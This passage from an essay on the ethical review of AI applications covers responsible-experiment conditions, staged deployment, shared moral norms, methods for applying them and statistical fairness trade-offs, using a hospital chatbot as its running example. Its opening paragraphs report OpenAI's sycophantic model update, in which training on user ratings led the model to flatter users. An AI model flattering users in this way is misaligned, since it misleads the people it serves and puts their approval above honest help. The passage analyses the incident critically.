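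The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery even though it is harmful. A larger test would have had the same flaw. A longer one might have done better, since OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. OpenAI ran no test designed to detect sycophancy before the launch, although it had discussed the risk for a while and was already researching emotional reliance.

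OpenAI identified the likely cause only afterwards. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately couldn't reveal this combined effect. Rismani and colleagues found the same weakness in measures that examine one component at a time.

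An expert tester's unease is a good reason to design another test, but this case doesn't show that hunches should outrank tests. One case can't show how often such hunches are right, and a company that stopped every launch when a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI could have given the model a few hundred mistaken opinions and counted how often it agreed, which would have taken days at most. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a launch over qualitative warnings even when the A/B results look good.

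### Responsible experiments in place of full understanding

If nobody can fully understand an application before deployment, requiring full understanding would mean refusing every application. Van de Poel proposes asking instead whether deployment would be a responsible experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and argues that introducing such a technology into society is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one.

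To answer it, he took the rules for research on people in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule, and sorted them under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He then adapted them into 16 conditions for technology. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to the hospital.

| Condition | What it could mean for the chatbot |
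|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Finish the scripted emergency tests first |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Nurses check conversations under confidentiality rules |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | A named clinician can switch it off |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Certain symptoms trigger a handover to a person |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Start with 50 patients, then 200 |
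| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | A short contract with the supplier |
| 7. No loss of resilience | Nurses keep answering some calls |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Patients get answers when the phone line is closed |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Hospital and supplier agree in writing who does what |
| 10. Informed subjects | Staff tell patients that the service is on trial |
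| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | The public authority over the hospital agrees |
| 12. Influence for the subjects | Patients help to set the stopping points |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | The phone line stays open |
| 14. Protection, exclusion or special benefit for vulnerable people | Patients who read little English start with a nurse |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Patients without smartphones don't pay for the savings |
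| 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation | Insurance covers injuries |

Van de Poel's conditions omit two familiar requirements of medical research, the first of which is individual informed consent. An experiment with technology may affect people whom nobody can identify in advance, and the information they would need may not exist yet. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person veto the experiment, however large its benefit to everyone else. Van de Poel replaces consent with conditions 10 and 11, then adds others, including influence and the freedom to withdraw, so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a few people. This works better for some applications than for others, since a patient can ring a nurse instead, but someone walking past a police camera can't withdraw without changing their route.

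Van de Poel also leaves out the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, arguing that nobody knows either well enough to calculate a ratio. Condition 8 requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit. That is a weak test for an application that could do serious harm, and reviewers who have estimates of the benefits and risks should still compare them. He presents the 16 conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and accepts that strong moral reasons can override any of them.

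OpenAI's update did well on one of the conditions, the ability to stop, since a working earlier version was available within days. It did badly on informing people, because the company expected a subtle change and didn't announce it in advance. The update also went from a small test to all users in two days.

Condition 5 amounts to staged deployment, and the 3/*n* rule can help decide how large each stage should be. After *n* clean uses, the failure rate could be as high as 3/*n*, so another *n* uses would at worst produce about three failures on average. If none occurs, this upper bound halves because the number of clean uses has doubled. Starting from 3,000 clean tests, a supplier could bring the bound below 1 in 100,000 in seven such stages, with no more than about three failures expected in any of them. If a single failure could kill someone, three is too many, and the stages should be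 smaller.

A use counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. One nurse who reads 50 conversations a week would need more than a year to review 3,000. Emergencies accumulate more slowly. At ten a month, the hospital would wait two and a half years for another 300, so it would have to pool results with other hospitals or keep relying on scripted tests.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

Supporters of precaution object that some experiments should not start at all, because staging protects people only from harms that appear early, stay small and can be undone. Van de Poel's own discussion of nuclear power gives an example of a late harm. After more than fifty years of operating reactors, we still know little about whether their waste will stay safe for 10,000 years. A cautious first stage also doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe. On this view, when a harm could be grave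 and irreversible, those who want to deploy an application should have to show that the harm won't happen, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

Van de Poel argues that a precautionary approach based on scenarios of unknown probability can miss the consequences that actually occur. A more common reply is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. If the trial's central estimate were exactly right, a programme would have about 105 fewer interval cancers each time it screened 500,000 women with AI support rather than without it.

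But the harm from delay is as uncertain as the benefit used to estimate it. Applying the trial's confidence interval to the rate under standard reading gives a range from about 310 fewer interval cancers to about 160 more. Anyone who argues that delay might lead to deaths should also mention that deploying too soon might, since the trial's data can't rule out either.

An application can sometimes be released on a limited scale while its outcomes are still being studied. About half of the women in the Swedish trial got AI-supported screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. Those figures could have justified offering AI support at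 a few more clinics before the final results arrived, but not at every clinic in the country.

The argument from delay is strongest when people have no alternative and there is already evidence that the application helps them. It was weak for GPT-4o, because users already had a working version and would have lost little by waiting another fortnight. The hospital's case is in between, because the team still has no figures on the harm that unanswered calls cause. Emergency department staff could start collecting them by asking every recent surgical patient who arrives whether they had tried to get advice first. A month or two of answers would give the reviewer a first estimate of the harm that waiting causes.

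## Which moral norms are shared widely enough to apply?

Suppose the hospital learns that its chatbot would help 900 of the 1,000 surgical patients it sends home each month. The other 100, who have no smartphone or read little English, would be worse off once the phone line closed. The outcomes are now fairly clear, but the reviewer still needs a moral norm to judge whether the trade is acceptable, and a reason for choosing that norm over another.

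Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against choosing principles for AI systems by picking the moral theory one believes is true, and his reasons apply to review bodies too. Each of the main theories in Western philosophy either leaves too much undecided or has implications in some cases that most people find very hard to accept. Even a reviewer who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Applying the theory anyway would impose one group's values on the rest.

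Reviewers therefore look for norms that people with different outlooks already accept. The best candidates are prohibitions on killing, injuring, deceiving and stealing, along with duties to keep promises and to help people who depend on you. These norms can rule out some applications, but they help much less in deciding how to divide benefits and burdens, as the hospital has to do.

### What people in different cultures approve of

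*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the prediction that 60 societies from six world regions would all approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The evidence came from ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a society. In 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, the study found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable.

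| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |

The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other passages about Chuuk supported respect for property.

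Most societies may care about fairness despite the low figure for dividing resources. The researchers counted a passage only if people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, so they left out the ample praise for sharing in general. A society could also seem to lack a value because ethnographers had written less about it.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each value. It again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The two studies share an author, a theory and an archive of ethnographies, so the second is a useful check on the first study's hand-coding but not an independent confirmation.

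The list has a serious gap for reviewers of AI because it contains no general rule against harming strangers. The instructions for coding respect for property even specify not stealing "from your group at least". An AI application often harms people its makers will never meet, so a norm that protects only group members isn't enough. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggests that hitting someone without permission would be a serious violation anywhere, and that this may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. He calls the first claim an intuition, but adds that even the youngest babies psychologists can test respond to such acts as wrong.

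### Where people rank norms differently

People who accept the same norms can still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how societies resolve such conflicts, but their impression was that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. Of 18 passages in which two of the seven values clashed without either being portrayed as bad, nine were conflicts between family and group.

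*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied people's moral priorities by having website visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people on each side, their ages and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

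Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. About 490,000 participants also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference, although some made it slightly stronger or weaker.

The differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters with similar answers:

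- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. These preferences differ mainly in strength, so a country with a weak preference for the young doesn't necessarily prefer the old.

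The participants were volunteers with internet access, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* notes that huge parts of Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East are missing from the map of participants. The study is therefore better evidence that priorities vary than of what people in any one country think.

Other research has found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports how people in 42 countries responded to the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. People in every country ranked three versions of the dilemma in the same order of acceptability, but those in Eastern countries were significantly less willing to accept the sacrifice than those in Western countries.

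*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for everyday behaviour. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities as much greater than the differences. Societies that stress individual rights are usually more permissive, though they may be stricter about behaviour that directly harms or disturbs others. Societies that stress tradition and group loyalty are stricter about behaviour that people find vulgar, even if it hurts nobody.

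Disagreement about fairness matters most for the hospital. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen et al., 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In every country, whether people accepted an inequality depended much more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. But countries differed over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality due to merit but not luck, was most common in the West. Many countries also had substantial support for the egalitarian view, which rejects both kinds of inequality, and the libertarian view, which accepts both.

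Some patients recovering from surgery may struggle to read English only because they were unlucky in where they went to school. A meritocrat would object if the chatbot served them worse for that reason, but a libertarian might not, even though both could sincerely tell the reviewer that they value fairness.

### Common morality

Some philosophers argue that norms such as not killing and not deceiving belong to a common morality, which people can use without first agreeing on a moral theory. Bernard Gert listed ten rules and allowed exceptions only where an impartial person could openly permit everyone to break the rule in the same circumstances. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress connect common morality with four principles of medical ethics. Van de Poel used these principles to sort his conditions for responsible experiments.

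The approach is attractive because it matches how people reason in practice. A surgeon, a nurse and a patient can all agree that a chatbot mustn't tell someone with a blood clot to wait, even if their reasons differ.

Critics question whether a common morality exists. Beauchamp and Childress define it as the norms shared by everyone committed to morality. If people who reject those norms don't count as committed to morality, it is hard to see what evidence, from a survey or elsewhere, could disprove the claim that a common morality exists.

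In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) defend the idea of a common morality against two further challenges. Rosamond Rhodes argues that medical ethics is a distinct field whose duties don't come from everyday morality. Robert Baker denies that a common morality exists and thinks that searching for one limits diversity and holds back moral change. Childress and Beauchamp reply that both critics misunderstand the theory and offer alternatives with serious problems. In their account, universal norms are only a core, and professions and communities can build more specific moralities around it.

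That answer makes a common morality more plausible but less useful for settling cases. Gert himself thought the four principles worked more like chapter headings than instructions. If a patient has stopped taking a heart drug and asks the chatbot not to tell the doctor, respect for autonomy supports keeping the secret, but avoiding harm supports telling the doctor.

The same difficulty arises when people use written principles to judge AI systems' answers. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of such judgements. Someone then has to interpret them, and two careful people may do so differently.

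### Human rights

Human rights law is more specific because governments have negotiated its wording and courts have interpreted it. It also helps with some questions of priority. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist aggregation, meaning a large total benefit to others doesn't automatically override them. A hospital that took a patient's right to life seriously couldn't justify a preventable death just by citing the total time the chatbot had saved everyone else.

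People have long disputed whether human rights are universal. In 1947, the year before the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that one society may regard as antisocial what another considers a human right (quoted in Curry and colleagues).

Gabriel cites the reply that people can support the same rights for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, others think rights come from a contract between citizens and the state, and a third group values rights as a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Efforts to enforce these rights have had some success in curbing state violence.

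Gabriel sees a trade-off between how much support a right has and how much guidance it gives. Rights against being harmed have wide support but only rule things out, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance about what to aim for but have much less support in practice. A reviewer could therefore cite widely accepted grounds for rejecting a chatbot that endangers patients, but would have more trouble showing that the hospital owes everyone round-the-clock advice.

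Another problem is that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a private company or its software. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that rights protect people against "standard threats", and Gabriel notes that digital technologies may create new ones. If they do, a reviewer who checks only existing rights could miss harms specific to AI.

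### Agreement for different reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term overlapping consensus for agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. One person might oppose a deceptive chatbot because they believe God forbids lying, and another because deception destroys trust. They only have to agree on principles for a particular subject, not on religion.

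AI ethics guidelines are partial evidence of such a consensus. Gabriel discusses Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's (2019) analysis of 84 documents, which found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice.

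Rawls's view allows people to accept a norm for different reasons, but it has a problem when they mean different things by it. Some people think fairness requires only an unbiased process, while others also look at who ends up better or worse off. The hospital team could call the chatbot fair because its answers are equally accurate for patients of every background, while a patient without a smartphone could call it unfair because only other people benefit.

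It is also unclear whose consensus the guidelines represent. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Collecting more documents only partly helps, because a review can count different commitments as support for the same principle. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a later review of 200 guidelines, groups doing good and avoiding harm under a single heading. Yet a hospital committed to doing good might launch the chatbot now, while one that put avoiding harm first might wait for another trial.

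*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion. The legitimacy of that consensus depends on first recognising people's right to discuss and influence these matters. By that standard, 84 documents written largely by companies and institutions in wealthy countries are a starting point for discussion.

### Fair procedures when people disagree

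When people can't agree on what is right, they may still agree on a fair way to decide. Gabriel considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to be under some human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

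*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* recommends using the veil to choose principles instead of deciding case by case, partly because the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large collection of choices. At the hospital, reviewers could imagine not knowing whether they will be the manager, a patient with a smartphone or a patient without one. They would probably be reluctant to close the phone line.

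The thought experiment doesn't always lead to one answer, however. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average welfare. If the chatbot greatly helped 900 patients and slightly harmed 100, it might be acceptable under Harsanyi's version but not under Rawls's. The agreement is also hypothetical, so it can't replace asking people what they think.

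Voting produces actual endorsement but has its own difficulties. Suppose the hospital asks three groups of equal size to rank its options:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Longer phone hours | Web page | Chatbot |
| Managers | Web page | Chatbot | Longer phone hours |
| Patients | Chatbot | Longer phone hours | Web page |

Two-thirds prefer longer phone hours to the web page, two-thirds prefer the web page to the chatbot, and two-thirds prefer the chatbot to longer phone hours. Whichever option the hospital chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid all such problems while meeting a few modest conditions. Gabriel concludes that a perfect voting system is unlikely to exist, but that democratic discussion can still expose the weaknesses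 of proposals and build support for better ones.

His later work puts more weight on what decision-makers owe the people affected. *A matter of principle?* (2025), written with Geoff Keeling, argues that it is not enough for AI to follow human intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. An abstract of the same argument on a University of Oxford page says these standards overlook the need to justify AI systems to those they affect, who may hold different values. Gabriel proposes using principles produced by fair processes. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that where norms of equal justice apply, AI should meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off.

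Fair procedures assume that people are free and equal, so they are not morally neutral. Someone who believes that women or members of another caste should have no say won't accept a process that gives them one. A review body that adopts such a procedure has taken a moral position and should be prepared to defend it.

### When shared norms have been wrong

People once widely accepted slavery and other practices that we now consider terrible. Slavery was compatible with some of the values in the table of cooperative behaviour. Curry and colleagues found that nearly every society approved of respecting property, but who could own what varied considerably, and in some places people could own other people. A reviewer in a slaveholding society could have approved a system for catching escaped slaves on the grounds that it protected property.

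Shared norms can also condemn people who have done nothing wrong. Bloom observes that every culture has moral views about sexual behaviour, including homosexuality, and he considers much of sexual morality a by-product of disgust. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a reviewer who relied on majority opinion might reject a health app for gay men. Wide disapproval is therefore a weak reason to reject an application unless someone can identify a person the application would wrong.

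Defenders of common morality can reply that the norm against harming people was sound all along, and that slaveholders wrongly limited whom it protected. This explanation of the mistake is reasonable, but it would have helped a reviewer at the time only if they had already questioned that limit. An opinion survey might not have led them to question it, particularly if it left out enslaved people.

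Moral preferences can also reflect an unjust society. In the self-driving car experiment, participants from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, although broader beliefs about equality may influence both those preferences and the level of inequality in a country. If the first explanation is right, an application that followed local preferences could reinforce the injustice that produced them.

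Reviewers can reduce this risk by hearing from the people an application would harm, especially if the usual consultation leaves them out. They can also ask whether an accepted norm protects everyone or only a favoured group. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since we may be making serious moral mistakes. Eriksson and colleagues also found that everyday norms have become more permissive over time. This is a reason to give approvals an expiry date and to avoid building today's moral judgements into systems that would be hard to alter.

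### Does agreement make a norm right?

Even if everyone accepted a norm, that would not show the norm was right. Curry and colleagues quote the philosopher David Hume in support of universal morals, but Hume also famously pointed out that statements about what is don't, by themselves, establish what ought to be.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a rule in 2017 that prohibits distinctions based on age, yet participants in the car experiment were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad told Inside Science that experts don't have to follow public preferences, especially those they find problematic. But the survey shows that officials who treat children and adults equally would have to explain their decision, and should expect a backlash if a car ever sacrificed a child.

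An evolutionary explanation of morality makes the problem harder. If humans came to value cooperation because it helped their ancestors survive, they might value it whether or not it was objectively right. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad consider it in relation to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

How a reviewer should treat widely shared norms depends on what they think morality is. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can treat agreement as evidence. This evidence is stronger if people reached agreement independently and against their own interests, and weaker if evolution or a shared tradition gave them all the same belief. The realist can then use widely shared norms as a starting point and revise them in response to argument.

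An anti-realist denies that moral facts exist independently of human attitudes, so shared norms can't be wrong by conflicting with such facts. The anti-realist can still criticise a society's norms for being inconsistent or based on false beliefs. For example, many slaveholders claimed freedom as a right for themselves and defended slavery with falsehoods about the people they enslaved. This criticism has less force against a slaveholder who is consistent and well informed. The anti-realist can oppose him, but can't say he has overlooked a moral fact.

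A reviewer who cares more about legitimacy than truth asks whether the body making a decision can justify its power to the people affected. This question suits review bodies because they make decisions for people who may never agree on moral philosophy. It also explains what was wrong with surveys that ignored enslaved people. But a fair process can still produce a bad decision, and some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, can't take part.

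To decide legitimately, the hospital's review body would have to speak to patients without smartphones before the phone line closes and publish its reasons for the final choice. If those patients still objected, the review body could overrule them, but it would have to say which of their interests it had given less weight and why.

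## How does a reviewer decide whether an application breaches those norms?

The hospital can't decide from shared norms alone what its chatbot should do about the patient who has secretly stopped taking a heart drug, because confidentiality and protection from harm conflict. Reviewers have several methods for getting from general norms to a verdict, and usually mix them. A reviewer can also use any of these methods to defend a verdict already reached for other reasons.

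### Fixed prohibitions

The simplest method is to list things no application may do and refuse any application that does one of them, whatever its benefits. UNESCO excludes social scoring in this way. The hospital might prohibit its chatbot from changing a dose or posing as a human.

A prohibition is quick to apply, and project teams know the limit before they start. It is also hard to bargain away when the launch date is close or the project's sponsor outranks the reviewer. Prohibitions work best where almost any exception would be a mistake, so they are poorly suited to the heart drug case. A patient could die if the rule were never to tell the doctor, but requiring that the doctor be told everything would expose someone who had skipped a vitamin pill.

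Teams can evade a prohibition by renaming what they build. If a city is barred from using social scoring, a team could propose the same system as a "community reliability index". Reviewers should therefore write down in plain words what the system does to people before they consult the list of prohibited uses.

### Making a norm specific

In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed dealing with conflicts between norms by specifying them, which means adding detail about who must do what, to whom, when and by what means. The narrower norm must remain a version of the original. Richardson offered this as an alternative to weighing norms by intuition, which gives other people little to check.

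The hospital could specify "keep patients' confidences" like this:

- The chatbot never passes on what patients tell it to relatives or employers.
- It tells the treating team only with the patient's agreement, unless the patient reports something that could kill or disable them within days.
- It explains this exception before the first conversation and again whenever it applies.

Engineers can build this rule and patients can read it. But every added clause gives the hospital a chance to include an exception it already wanted, such as "unless the information would help improve services". The reviewer can judge whether an exception is fair by asking what confidentiality is for. Confidentiality lets patients speak openly and control what others know about them. The emergency exception limits that control to protect the patient, whereas the exception for improving services limits it for the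 hospital's benefit.

### Comparison with settled cases

Reviewers can also start from cases people already agree on, a method called casuistry. They pick one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly wrong, work out what makes each one clear, and see which the new case resembles more.

Suppose a nurse on the phone line hears that a patient has stopped taking a heart drug. She would normally urge him to talk to his doctor. If he refused and the danger was serious, she would tell the doctor herself and let the patient know. A hospital that sold recordings of such calls to an insurer would clearly do wrong. An alert from the chatbot to the doctor is much closer to the nurse telling the doctor than to the hospital selling recordings. One important difference is that people who phone a nurse know a professional is listening, while someone typing to a chatbot at midnight may assume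 that nobody is. This is a reason to warn patients in advance.

People with different moral theories can often agree on cases, and comparing cases brings out facts that a principle might leave out. But a poorly chosen case can mislead. If the project team compares the chatbot to a leaflet, it will find no duty to act on what patients say, because patients don't tell a leaflet about their problems. A reviewer can guard against this by asking a critic of the project to choose a case too.

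### The proportionality test

Many courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. A review body can ask the same four questions, stopping if the answer to any of them is no:

1. **Is the aim legitimate?** Preventing a death is a legitimate reason to break a confidence, but lowering the hospital's insurance premium isn't.
2. **Is the measure suitable?** If the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday, it invades the patient's privacy for nothing.
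3. **Is it necessary?** The chatbot could first explain the danger and offer to connect the patient to a nurse. An alert is necessary only if such milder steps would not work as well.
4. **Is the balance acceptable?** The harm to be weighed includes patients who hide things from the chatbot once they learn that it can tell their doctor.

The questions on suitability and necessity are largely factual, so a reviewer can use the test to find a bad design before anyone has to argue about values. Balance is much harder to judge because lives and privacy have no common unit. A reviewer who wants to approve a project can weigh a large, vague benefit against a small, precise harm.

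A team can also rig the test by how it states the aim. If the aim is "to alert doctors automatically", then automatic alerts are necessary by definition. The aim should describe a result for people and not mention the system.

### Reflective equilibrium

Sometimes a principle leads to a verdict the reviewer can't accept. In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people then revise either the principle or their judgement about the case, and continue until the two fit.

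The hospital's reviewer might start with the principle that the chatbot should alert the doctor whenever doing so would reduce a patient's risk. The chatbot would then have to report everyone who admitted to drinking a glass of wine with their painkillers. That seems intrusive, so the reviewer limits the principle to serious danger. The reviewer then imagines a dying patient who understands the danger and has decided to stop treatment. An adult capable of making that decision has a right to refuse a drug, so the principle needs to distinguish informed refusal from confusion. A chatbot can't do this reliably, so the reviewer concludes that a nurse should ring the patient before anyone alerts the doctor.

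This method leaves every belief open to revision, so it can correct mistaken assumptions built into the other methods. That also makes it the easiest to abuse, because a reviewer can always revise whichever belief counts against the project. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down their firm judgements before seeing the proposal, and by accepting a new principle only if they would also accept it in a rival's project. Even then, beliefs that fit together perfectly can still be wrong, like those of a consistent slaveholder.

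### When two accepted ideas of fairness conflict

A benefits office uses a score to flag claims for checking. In both groups of claimants, A and B, half the flagged claims are wrong, and the score flags 60% of the wrong claims. But 20% of group A's claims are wrong, compared with 10% of group B's.

| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
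| Wrong claims missed | 80 | 40 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 900 |
| Correct claims flagged (false alarms) | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 15% | 6.7% |

The office can argue that the score is fair because a flag means the same thing in both groups. Someone in group A who filled in the form correctly can reply that they are more than twice as likely to be investigated as someone in group B who did the same. Both statements are true, and each is based on an idea of fairness that many people accept.

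Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these figures:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group's claims that are wrong. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that the score flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of wrong claims that the score misses.

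The equation follows from counting. Out of all claims, a share *p* × (1 − FNR) are wrong and flagged. Each of these comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, which is exactly one in this example. Dividing the false alarms by the share of correct claims, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

- Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15
- Group B: 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.067

If *p* differs between groups, a score that raises any false alarms can't have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it can't remove the conflict unless the score becomes perfect.

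Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal miss rates, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

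The benefits office could use a different threshold for each group, but this would create other problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a common threshold, the false positive rates are 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the two groups' miss rates nearly equal. However, only about 54% of the people flagged in group B would then be true positives, compared with 73% in group A. The change would also cause many more false positives in group B without preventing any in group A. And the office could treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

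Some philosophers doubt that the false positive rate measures fairness, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using it that way. One reason for doubt is that a group's rate depends on who else belongs to it. If 800 people with simple, obviously correct claims joined group A and none of them were flagged, its rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, even though nobody already in the group would be treated better.

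Still, the gap can do harm. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the two groups by the fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag delays payment by 30 days, people with correct claims wait an extra 4.5 days on average in group A and two days in group B.

The reviewer has to choose which inequality matters more, because arithmetic can't settle that. As Chouldechova stresses, fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice depends largely on what happens after a flag. If an official spends ten minutes checking a file and the payment arrives on time, it is reasonable to make flags equally reliable. If the office stops someone's rent money, the burden of false alarms should count for much more. If a flag brings help with the form, the people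 the score misses lose out.

The reviewer should also ask why group A has more wrong claims. Inspectors may have checked that group more closely in the past and so found more errors, or its members may struggle with a badly translated form. Amsterdam piloted a welfare score that turned out to be biased, which is a reason not to take such data on trust. The best remedy may be to continue payments during a check, so that false alarms do less harm. Whatever the reviewer decides, the written reasons should make sense to someone in group A whose claim was correct but flagged by the score.

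### What consent and objections count for

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, which is why surgery isn't assault. But consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse without serious loss. A claimant who has to tick a box to get rent money can't realistically refuse. People can also consent only for themselves, so a patient can let the hospital store his own medical details but not those of a friend he mentions. Children can't validly consent to some things, so a teenager's enjoyment of a romantic chatbot doesn't justify it.

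How much an objection counts should depend on its content, and no objection should be an automatic veto. An objection that points out a harm the team has missed is evidence, and the reviewer should investigate it even if nobody else complains. Someone who claims a right, such as the right not to be searched without suspicion, needs an answer that does more than cite how many people are in favour. Dislike alone is a weaker reason, though it matters if a service depends on trust. A lack of objections is weak evidence of acceptance when people don't know the application exists.

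### When benefits may outweigh harm to a few

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Most people think the station should do it, however many viewers are watching. As with the rights Gabriel describes, the total benefit to others doesn't determine the right choice.

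Critics reply that we let people drive for convenience even though we know some will die. A common answer is that nearly everyone who faces the risks of traffic also benefits from it, and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The technician is already suffering and gets nothing in return.

Suppose a hospital found that each year its chatbot would prompt six patients with dangerous symptoms to seek help in time, but wrongly reassure one. The benefit is as serious as the harm, and any patient who uses the chatbot could be helped or harmed. A reviewer could reasonably approve it, provided that the team can't easily prevent the wrong reassurance.

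Closing the phone line is harder to justify. The patients who can't use the chatbot would bear a risk without sharing the benefit, and the hospital could protect them by keeping two nursing posts.

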